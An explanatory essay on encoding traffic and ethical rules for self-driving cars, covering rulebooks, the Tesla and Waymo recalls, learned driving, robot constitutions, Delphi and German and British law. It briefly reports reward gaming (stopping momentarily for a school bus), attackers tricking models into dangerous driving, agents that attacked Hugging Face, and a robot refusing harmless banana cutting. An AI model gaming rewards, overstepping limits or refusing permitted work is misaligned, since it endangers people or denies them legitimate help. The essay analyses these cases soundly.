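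Small differences in risk cause another difficulty. Pulling out might carry a two-in-a-million chance of a collision and standing still a one-in-a-million chance. If the top rule compares those chances exactly, the car will stand still, and the lower rules will hardly ever affect its choices because two trajectories almost never carry identical risks. Programmers have to treat small differences in risk as ties, which means choosing another threshold.

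### How a rulebook selects a trajectory

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, present a more flexible kind of ranking, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a trajectory, with zero meaning that the trajectory follows the rule and higher scores meaning worse violations. The scores are also meant to guide a car that has to break a rule. If a speed rule scores only 0 or 1, slowing down doesn't improve the score of a car that has already exceeded the limit, so it is better to score how long the car stays above it. A rule against hitting people can score the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid someone will at least brake.

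The ranking of the rules can be partial. One rule may rank above another, two may share a rank, or the engineers may leave the matter open. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Here r(x) is x's score on rule r, and r′ > r means r′ ranks above r. In words, x may break a rule more badly than y only if x does better than y on a more important rule.

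The example below has three rules. It omits the rule against collisions that would come first in a real rulebook, because all the trajectories here score zero on it.

| Trajectory | Blocked (1 = yes) | Metres over the line | Metres short of a 1 m gap to the stalled car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass close | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the blockage rule ranks above the other two, which the engineers haven't ranked against each other. Passing close breaks both lower rules, but it is better overall than waiting because it does better on the blockage rule. Passing wide is better than waiting for the same reason. Neither way of passing is better than the other, because passing close does worse on the gap rule, passing wide does worse on the line rule, and they do equally well on the blockage rule. The rulebook therefore requires the car to pass but lets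 the car's builder choose how.

The car passes wide if the manufacturer ranks the gap above the line, and close if it ranks the line above the gap. The manufacturer could also give the two rules the same rank and add up their scores. With equal weights, both trajectories score 1.0, so a slight change in either weight determines which one the car takes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* points out that an ordinary cost function is a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank, and a strict priority order is a rulebook in which no two rules have the same rank.

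Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a rule at the very bottom without reversing any preference the rulebook already contains. A company could therefore add local details to a shared international rulebook. The exception for stalled cars is different because it puts a blockage rule above an existing rule about the line, which reverses the earlier preference for waiting. The engineers would have to check what else this change reverses.

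### Rulebooks in tests, 2019 to 2026

Censi and colleagues tried different rulebooks on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test, the car had to overtake a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when keeping its distance from the vehicle ranked above staying in its lane, and squeezed past within the lane when the order was reversed. In another test, they simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because this gave it more room to brake before impact. When collisions that were its own fault counted as worse than those others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

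The company's working software had about 15 rules. The paper estimates that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. It puts human safety first and treats the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion.

Later researchers have worked mainly on making such rankings quick to compute. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied rulebooks to the mathematics of steering and braking. Its sequel, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), no longer allowed gaps in the ranking, so every pair of rules was comparable. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two planners for fully ranked rules on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The planners tied in 117 scenes, and both followed all five rules in most scenes, so the ranking was seldom needed to resolve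 a conflict.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking of rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order then have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top one is worse than breaking the other three together. This works when each rule is either kept or broken, but when violations come in degrees, a large violation of a minor rule can outweigh a small violation of a major one.

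Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, accept this limitation in exchange for speed. Their planner sorts rules into four tiers, with safety first, then traffic law, comfort and efficiency, and gives each tier a weight orders of magnitude larger than the next. It squares each violation, so tiny ones carry almost no penalty. It penalises crossing a line by a centimetre one ten-thousandth as much as crossing it by a metre. It typically plans in 28 milliseconds and records how far it broke each rule, so engineers can review the violations afterwards. In simulations of 150 Waymo scenes, it kept the safety and traffic rules almost as often as the recorded human drivers. The average gap was 0.04 percentage points, though for speed limits it was 2.3. The researchers call the planner a prototype and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

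Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules and found that their rankings agreed well with people's preferences between trajectories. They also describe two real cases, in which a Waymo car swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it and a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the puddle case as one where comfort ranked above staying on the correct side of the road. The car's behaviour fits that interpretation but doesn't show that its software contained such a ranking.

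The newest work deals with uncertainty and context. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the method to control under risk. *DriveJudge* (2026), a system for grading drives, uses an AI model to decide which rules are relevant to each scene. Such a model could disregard the rule against crossing the line when a stalled car blocks the lane, even if no one had written that exception. Anyone inspecting the car would then have to trust the model's judgment about when a rule matters.

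### Changing the law instead of breaking it

With a rulebook, a car that crosses the line to pass the stalled vehicle still breaks a rule, though for a good reason. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright argues in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* that legal duties shouldn't work this way. She follows Immanuel Kant, who distinguished duties of justice, which the state may enforce, from ethical duties, which it may not. A state that enforces two contradictory duties punishes people whatever they do, and nobody could consent to that. Wright concludes that when enforceable duties conflict, the authorities must revise them until they are consistent.

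In her example, a town's laws require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid stopping in front of military bases. Then someone puts up a stop sign in front of a base. She says neither duty is justly enforceable there until an authority settles the conflict. The authority may decide either way, and different places may decide differently.

Lawmakers have already written exceptions to some rules against crossing road lines. The UK Highway Code generally forbids crossing a solid white centre line, but allows it when the road is clear to pass a stationary vehicle, or a bicycle, horse or maintenance vehicle going at 10 mph or less. A self-driving car programmed with that rule would lawfully pass a stalled car. Goodall cites a looser exception in Virginia, which permits crossing "provided such movement can be made safely". He observes that this seems to make the move legal as long as the car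 doesn't crash, so the developer still has to decide what is safe. An exception can also leave the car stuck. California forbids drivers to stop and block traffic unless the stop is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. Under that wording, the rule against crossing the line takes priority over the duty not to block the road, so the car stays where it is.

Answer set programming is a way of writing rules with defaults and exceptions that a computer can apply. The British exception might look like this:

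forbidden(cross) ← line, not exception

exception ← blocked, clear

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and "not" means that the program can't prove what follows. If the program is told only that there is a line, it can't prove an exception, so it concludes that crossing is forbidden. If it is then told that the lane is blocked and the road is clear, it can prove the exception and withdraws that conclusion. Classical logic can't do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion that followed from the earlier facts.

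The program's results are "answer sets", which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. For the stop sign at the base, the rules could be

stop ← sign, not go

go ← base, not stop

When both facts are true, there are two answer sets, one in which the driver must stop and one in which he must go. This shows the conflict, and someone has to add a preference between the two. If the rules had no "not" in their conditions and required both stopping and not stopping, there would be no consistent answer.

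In answer set programming, "not" means that something can't be shown to be true, which can be dangerous in a car. If a programmer defines "clear" as "not oncoming", a car in thick fog will treat the road as clear because it can't establish that anything is coming. A safe rule needs the language's separate symbol for what is known to be false.

Wright accepts this kind of logic with reservations, because it may leave both conflicting defaults in the program permanently and store the preference between them elsewhere. She thinks a logic of belief revision may be better, because it rewrites the rule itself, so anyone who reads it sees the exception. That seems right for a public code that drivers and courts have to read. But a legislature may take years to revise a law, and until then Wright's theory doesn't determine what the car should do. She says that, strictly as a matter of law, the car's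 makers may resolve the conflict however they like.

### Tesla's exception for stop signs

Tesla once programmed its own exception to a traffic law. In October 2020, it began releasing software that let cars in its Full Self-Driving beta programme roll through some junctions with stop signs on every approach, where US law requires a full stop. According to Tesla's recall report, a car could do this only if it was going slower than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), all the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

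The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, met with Tesla about the feature in January 2022. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue. NHTSA's reason for the recall was that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash.

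Like the exception for the stalled car, the rolling-stop exception has a default and a list of conditions. But a car behind an obstacle can't finish its journey without crossing the line, while stopping fully at a stop sign delays a car by only a couple of seconds. The full stop also protects people the car has failed to detect. An exception that applies only when the car detects nobody is least safe when the software fails to recognise someone, as in Tempe. The best argument for rolling is that human drivers expect it, but a driver behind a self-driving car ought to be ready for it to stop at a stop sign.

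NHTSA doesn't enforce traffic law, which is up to the states, but it treated the rolling stop as a safety defect and has kept to that approach. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for several faults, including driving straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to stop fully at some stop signs. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that they had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Most of these violations look like mistakes, while speeding is more often a deliberate exception. Also in October 2025, after drivers reported that a Tesla mode called Mad Max exceeded speed limits, NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the person behind the wheel was responsible for obeying the law.

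Since July 2026, a California law has let police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, whether the violation was a fault or a choice. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to drive legally, which it defines as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This definition allows some errors, but a planned violation would be hard to justify under it, because a car programmed to roll through every quiet junction is certain to break the law.

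A 2021 German law addresses the stalled car almost directly. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who looks at the data and decides whether to allow it. This would get the car past the obstacle within minutes, with a person responsible for crossing the line, but it depends on enough supervisors being free. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some asked staff to confirm first. So many requests came in at once that cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

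## Rules in cars that learn to drive from examples

An engineer can change which of two rules takes priority only if she can find them in the software, and a car that learned to drive from examples may not contain such rules. Its behaviour comes from a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number represents "Do not cross the double line".

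Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and that a car can learn them from recordings of people driving. His example was that most drivers would steer around a large puddle if the oncoming lane were empty. Other companies combine the two approaches. In December 2025 Waymo described a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories, and a separate layer in the car that checks those trajectories. Nvidia's software for Mercedes-Benz runs a learned driving system alongside a conventional safety system.

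### Training by imitation and by reward

In imitation learning, engineers give the network the sensor readings from a moment of real driving, and it outputs a trajectory. The training program measures how far this is from what the person actually did, then adjusts the network's numbers to shrink the average gap. A simple measure of that gap is

L = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − y|²

where x is the sensor data at one of N recorded moments, y is the person's trajectory and f(x) is the network's. Nothing in L refers to right and wrong. If the person rolled through a stop sign, rolling through it is the correct answer.

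A network trained to minimize its average error against recorded steering can choose a path that no driver took. If half the drivers steer left round a fallen branch and half steer right, the single output with the smallest average error is straight ahead, into the branch. Engineers avoid this by having the network assign probabilities to several trajectories instead of outputting one.

Small mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake each time. If it always recovers at once, it will make 0.1 mistakes on average in ten seconds. But a mistake may put the car in a situation no recorded driver faced, so it has no example to copy. If every later decision is then wrong too, the average rises to about five.

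Reinforcement learning, the method Li and Okhrin used, deals with this better because the software practises in a simulator and gets into trouble there. The training program adjusts the network to earn more reward. But the reward is only an approximate measure of what the engineers wanted. If they reward a car for stopping near a school bus, it may learn to stop for an instant and drive on.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that both kinds of learning find correlations in data but don't give a machine any understanding of what the data mean. A network that always stops for school buses in tests may have learned to respond to the flashing lights, or to the colour yellow. It won't be clear which until the network encounters a white bus with its lights flashing.

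### Four places to put a prohibition

American states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm to signal that children are getting on or off. Engineers have four main ways to add this rule to a system that learns to drive from examples.

They can choose the data by deleting every recording in which a driver passes such a bus. But with millions of hours of recordings, they need a program to find those cases, and it has to recognise the bus, the lights and the act of passing. Writing that program means writing the rule, though it runs in a data centre, where people have time to check its output. The car must also learn from the good examples that remain, and there may be hardly any for an unusual bus.

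They can penalise passing the bus during practice. But the penalty is only one part of the reward, so the car may still learn to pass the bus when waiting would delay it long enough, just as a long delay outweighed the 60-point penalty for crossing a double line.

Designers can add a rule-based checker, which tests each trajectory the network proposes and vetoes those that break a written rule. The safe-distance formula can serve as one such test. Evans and colleagues favour limits that designers impose from outside. They imagine a machine that uses a hidden calculation to decide who gets free coffee, and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about old women, so its makers have to restrict what it does. But a checker usually depends on the same perception software as the rest of the car. If that software misses flashing lights, the checker won't veto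 a trajectory that ignores them. The car also needs a fallback after a veto, and stopping is a bad choice on a level crossing.

Finally, if the driving software includes a language model, engineers can give it the rule in English. They then don't have to define every predicate, but the model may misinterpret the rule, or interpret it correctly and still produce a trajectory that breaks it.

### Waymo and the school buses

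In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars after media reports that one had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

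In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In effect, the update reversed the order of two rules, so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of a vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

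By late January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four of the Austin violations came after the update. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so the conflict over priority may not have been the only cause.

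The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

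No change in the ranking of rules would have prevented that, because the car had the right rule and received a wrong answer about the facts. A different default might have. If the employee had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited a minute or so for nothing, whereas a wrong "No" could kill a child. It would make sense to require stronger evidence for "No", such as a second person's agreement. Waymo also worked on recognition. It met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

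In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is hard to reconcile with the January figures, in which only about four of Austin's two dozen cases happened after that point, unless many more followed or NHTSA counted differently. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations, because someone has to notice and report a violation before a citation is issued.

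### Why a clear law was not enough

The law here has little of the open texture that troubled Hart. Texas requires drivers to stop for the bus's signals and remain stopped. Waymo evidently knew this, since its cars usually stopped. In the autumn cases, a second instruction overrode the instruction to stop after a change to a different part of the software. Neither instruction would have looked wrong on paper, and the error appeared only when new predictions made both apply at once.

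Human drivers break this law too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car moved off again. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that Waymo's cars did better. That may well be true, but it can't be judged from totals, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would also count how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

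When a human driver illegally passes a bus, the next driver may not repeat the mistake, but a fault in a software release is in every car that runs it. Shared software also meant that Waymo could correct its whole fleet in 12 days, which no police force could do with human drivers.

### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that models that read English have removed that obstacle. Their constitutions are lists of rules in ordinary language that engineers place in front of every request to an AI model.

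The researchers generated their rules from images of dangerous scenes. They started with ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing household and office tasks. A model proposed an addition that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator put it into the picture. From the new picture, the model wrote situations, good and bad instructions for a robot, and rules forbidding the bad instructions. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

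This produces thousands of rules, many nearly identical. The researchers had a model go through the list and keep a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. In some versions, a model also generated a case in which following a rule would be wrong, then amended the rule to account for it, and repeated this up to ten times. This process softened the absolute ban on injuring people in Asimov's first law to allow for minimising harm, so that a robot could perform life-saving surgery.

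To measure the results, the team built a set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. The questions came from the altered pictures, American hospitals' injury reports, and invented dilemmas. People voted on whether each instruction was undesirable, and the model judged whether the same instruction violated the constitution. The model's score was the percentage of cases in which it agreed with the people. The researchers also ran the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

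| Constitution | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short text about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution has the highest average across the two columns, 84.3 per cent, which is the paper's headline result. In normal use, though, it raised the score by only about four points compared with no constitution, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent. Those words contain almost no information, so the model must already have most of the competence, as the researchers acknowledge. The model without a constitution also had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which probably lowered its score.

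The long constitution is more useful when the model's own judgment has gone wrong, because even someone who thinks cruelty is good can tell that a robot has left a fenced area. This favours specific rules, but the top-scoring constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, and a car can't consult that ten times a second. Amending a constitution doesn't reliably improve it. After ten rounds of amendment, Asimov's laws scored 81.5 per cent in normal use, lower than before.

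In one small driving test, the team took seven commands from earlier research in which attackers had tricked a model into dangerous driving, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. A second model then checked the commands. It judged five of the seven correctly with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven with certain constitutions. That is an improvement of only two commands, and guessing would have got four right.

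In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. The rule was reasonable, but the model applied it without common sense, much as a hard constraint leaves a car waiting behind a branch. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can work without common sense to interpret it. They intend their own constitution for research only and want people to edit constitutions for each setting.

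### Models that read the traffic code

Carmakers already have a written set of rules in the traffic code, and several papers from 2026 use language models to translate it into a form that cars can apply. Collenette and colleagues translated the Highway Code into the programming language Prolog by hand. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (September 2026) guides a language model through translating traffic rules into Prolog in four steps. It reports that no fully automatic method yet exists for turning raw traffic rules into usable logic, partly because the rules rely on background knowledge that they don't state.

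*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) uses one model to write a program from the text of a regulation and another to check whether the program is faithful to the text and point out gaps. The models repeat this until the second approves the program and the compiler, which turns it into runnable form, accepts it. The compiler catches only errors in notation, so if both models misinterpret "dense traffic" in the same way, the mistake will pass both checks.

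A language model may also interpret a law correctly but apply it to a situation the law doesn't cover. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that language models often retrieved irrelevant provisions or missed ones that applied, so its method links each provision to a structured description of the traffic scene. With Chinese law and 5,897 scenarios, this improved the matching of laws to scenes by 29.1 per cent. The accuracy of the resulting requirements rose by 36.9 per cent for things a car must do and 38.2 per cent for things it must not do. The researchers also built a monitor that checks a car's compliance as it drives. The percentages measure improvement over a weaker method, and don't by themselves show how often the monitor is right.

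Such tools could save a lot of work when a car enters a new country or a legislature changes a rule. They would not have helped much in Austin, because nobody there had misread the law.

### Delphi and learned moral judgment

Traffic codes don't mention most of what a decent person avoids. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn what to avoid from examples. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans working online. Given a phrase, Delphi outputs a short verdict. Although no one wrote it a rule about bears and children, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

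Delphi's answers matched people's on 92.8 per cent of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The comparison favours Delphi, because the test questions came from the same collection as its training data. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers showed it some examples first, so part of the gap probably comes from Delphi's familiarity with how those people answer. The results don't show how Delphi compares with the models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

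*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an early version of Jiang and colleagues' paper on Delphi, objects that the training data mix morality with other things. Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy negatively, which is a medical matter, and did the same for Mormons drinking coffee, a religious one. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral psychologists find no clear line between moral and social norms. The mixture could matter for a car, because its planner has to treat rudeness differently from danger.

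Delphi also made plainer errors. When given about 8,000 statements that some group has a particular human right, it denied the right in 1.3 per cent of them, most often for poor and homeless people. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive. It also misjudged unusual combinations, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where it seems to have given too much weight to the jobs. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers found that Delphi struggled with acts that might be illegal. They gave the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

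Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with written principles. Their hybrid version splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill". It then searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 per cent better on questions designed to make Delphi fail and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

### Whether a car could learn not to siphon

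A car trained only on recordings of driving would learn nothing about siphoning fuel, because nobody in the recordings does it. That gap is harmless as long as the network outputs only trajectories. The taxi with a robotic arm would need broader software, probably including a language model trained on a great deal of text about theft. One of Google DeepMind's generated constitutions includes the rule "I should respect the privacy and property of others", although its rules came from altered pictures of homes and offices. So a general ban on taking property, broad enough to cover fuel, can emerge without anyone writing it.

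A model like Delphi would probably stop a taxi from siphoning petrol on an ordinary day. Cases where there is a reason to take the petrol are harder. If Delphi could wrongly classify running a red light as acceptable because the driver is in a hurry, a similar model might wrongly classify taking a neighbour's petrol as acceptable because a passenger is late. The verdict also depends on how the software describes the act. The model would be likely to reject "siphon petrol from a stranger's car" but might accept "transfer fuel from nearest available source", and a planner looking for fuel is more likely to produce the second description.

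A model can also correctly classify an act as wrong and still do it, as some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Learned common sense is therefore a useful second safeguard against siphoning, but it is a poor reason to leave out the list of approved filling stations, which takes almost no effort to write.

### Reading a rule and testing a habit

Anyone can read a written rule and look for gaps in it, but inspectors have to check learned behaviour mainly through tests. If a car has no failures in n independent encounters with stopped school buses, inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To show at that confidence level that it fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 in a row without a failure.

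Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Peña. At 5,000 a week, that test would take six weeks. But the August release showed that changing the prediction software can alter what a car does at a bus, so in principle the count starts again with each update. The test also has to include rare encounters. One of the January violations involved a bus on a special-needs route, and a test made up mostly of ordinary buses would reveal little about buses that look or behave differently.

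Learned behaviour works better than programmed rules in situations that nobody listed. On 23 January 2026 a girl ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo taxi hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school. If Waymo's estimate is roughly right, the car reacted better than a person would have to a child it couldn't have seen coming, even though the same fleet broke an explicit law about buses.

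A written veto is most useful when the forbidden act is easy to define, a mistake could be fatal and waiting does little harm. Passing a school bus with its stop arm out meets all three conditions. The draft British principle that cars should be considerate around pedestrians fails the first, because a checker would need a definition of "considerate". A network trained on examples of millions of drivers letting people cross may capture the idea better than any definition an engineer could write.

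## Who decides which rules are written down

Many rules for self-driving cars are written by more than one group. Legislators, regulators, manufacturers, owners and the public have all had some part, though some have had a far larger part than others. For example, civil servants chose the word "considerate" for Britain's draft safety principles, but the engineers who build a car will have to decide how many centimetres it must keep from a pedestrian to be considerate.

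| Who | A rule they have fixed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | German law bars cars from ranking lives by personal features | How much property damage justifies avoiding a small risk of injury |
| Regulators | Teslas may not be designed to roll through stop signs | Which other small violations count as safety defects |
| Manufacturers | Waymo won't direct a car away while someone is standing close to it | Very little, because the car has to do something |
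| Owners | How assertively a Tesla drives, by choosing a mode | Everything the menu doesn't offer |
| The public | Nothing binding | Nearly everything |

Manufacturers have written most of the rules, usually without announcing them. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking and the Waymo instruction behind the school-bus recall were company decisions, and official documents explained them only after something went wrong.

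### The German rules of 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired this Ethics Commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of a motoring club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. The government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

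Rule 7 puts human life first when danger is unavoidable, so the car must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

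In Rule 8, the commission held that nobody can program choices between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that considers all the circumstances may find that he was not to blame. The commission thought programmers could not readily turn such verdicts into instructions written in advance. That is a good reason to distrust any formula for these cases, but if the car's makers write no rule, the car will still do whatever its ordinary planning produces, such as braking in its lane.

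The 20 rules cover killing in some detail but barely address assault. A car that creeps up to a man's shins without hurting him breaks none of them, unless the movement counts as an avoidable risk. The rules also don't forbid taking property, and the idea behind rule 7 would support plugging a taxi into a farmer's socket to keep a passenger from freezing.

### The 2021 law and what an engineer must still decide

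Germany made part of this binding in 2021, when parliament amended the Road Traffic Act. The purpose, according to the federal government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*), was to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. Section 1e of the amended Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If lives are at risk whichever way the car goes, the system must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translated from the German).

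An engineer can meet the second requirement partly by leaving out information, as the Munich planner does with age and sex. But the car can't ignore age completely. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so the car should slow down more for a child. Its perception software needs to identify children, but the software that chooses between unavoidable collisions must not use that information. Somebody has to decide when the collision software takes over, because the probability of a crash rises gradually and there is no clear point at which a collision becomes unavoidable.

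The priority of life over property also needs a number. Suppose a car could avoid a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian by driving into an empty shop front and doing $50,000 of damage. If life always comes first, the car should hit the shop. But at the American value of $9.4 million for a prevented death, avoiding that risk is worth $9.40, far less than the damage. The German provision covers unavoidable harm, so it doesn't settle how to treat a risk this small.

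It also doesn't settle whether the car may decide whom to save by comparing the number of people at risk. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, observe that the commission was clear on uncontroversial points and inconclusive on contested ones. Rule 9, for example, forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. A later explanation of the rules added that software can't save the driver unconditionally, but that his wellbeing "cannot be put last, either". This rules out both extremes but doesn't tell an engineer how much risk a passenger should bear to protect a pedestrian.

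### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a general standard. The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally where it is meant to travel. When judging its safety, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of principles. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without the cars.

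The phrase comes from the law for human drivers, where it is the benchmark for safe driving, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. It describes someone better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department held six workshops to find out what the public thought of it. Support was moderate, and many participants found the phrase ambiguous. They could easily describe how such a person drives, but tended not to express this as an accident rate.

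The UK Government also considered setting a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. One reason was that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, as in America, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars have a lower death rate. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would take 34 years to drive that far.

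The draft instead describes behaviour. Under one principle, which matters especially for cars that learn to drive from data, any data a company uses from human drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. A company that trains a car on recordings of ordinary driving would therefore have to consider how many of the drivers were speeding.

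None of this has legal force yet. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department will now analyse the responses to the draft, and a consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework should follow around the turn of the year. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The minister can't authorise any car under the Act until both Houses approve the statement. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that the government is aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots, but they must already show that their cars are as safe as a competent and careful driver.

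### A general standard and a list of rules

The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows that an inspector can apply a general standard, unlike a list, to an event nobody foresaw. A careful and competent driver who has just hit something stops and looks, whether or not anyone has listed the case.

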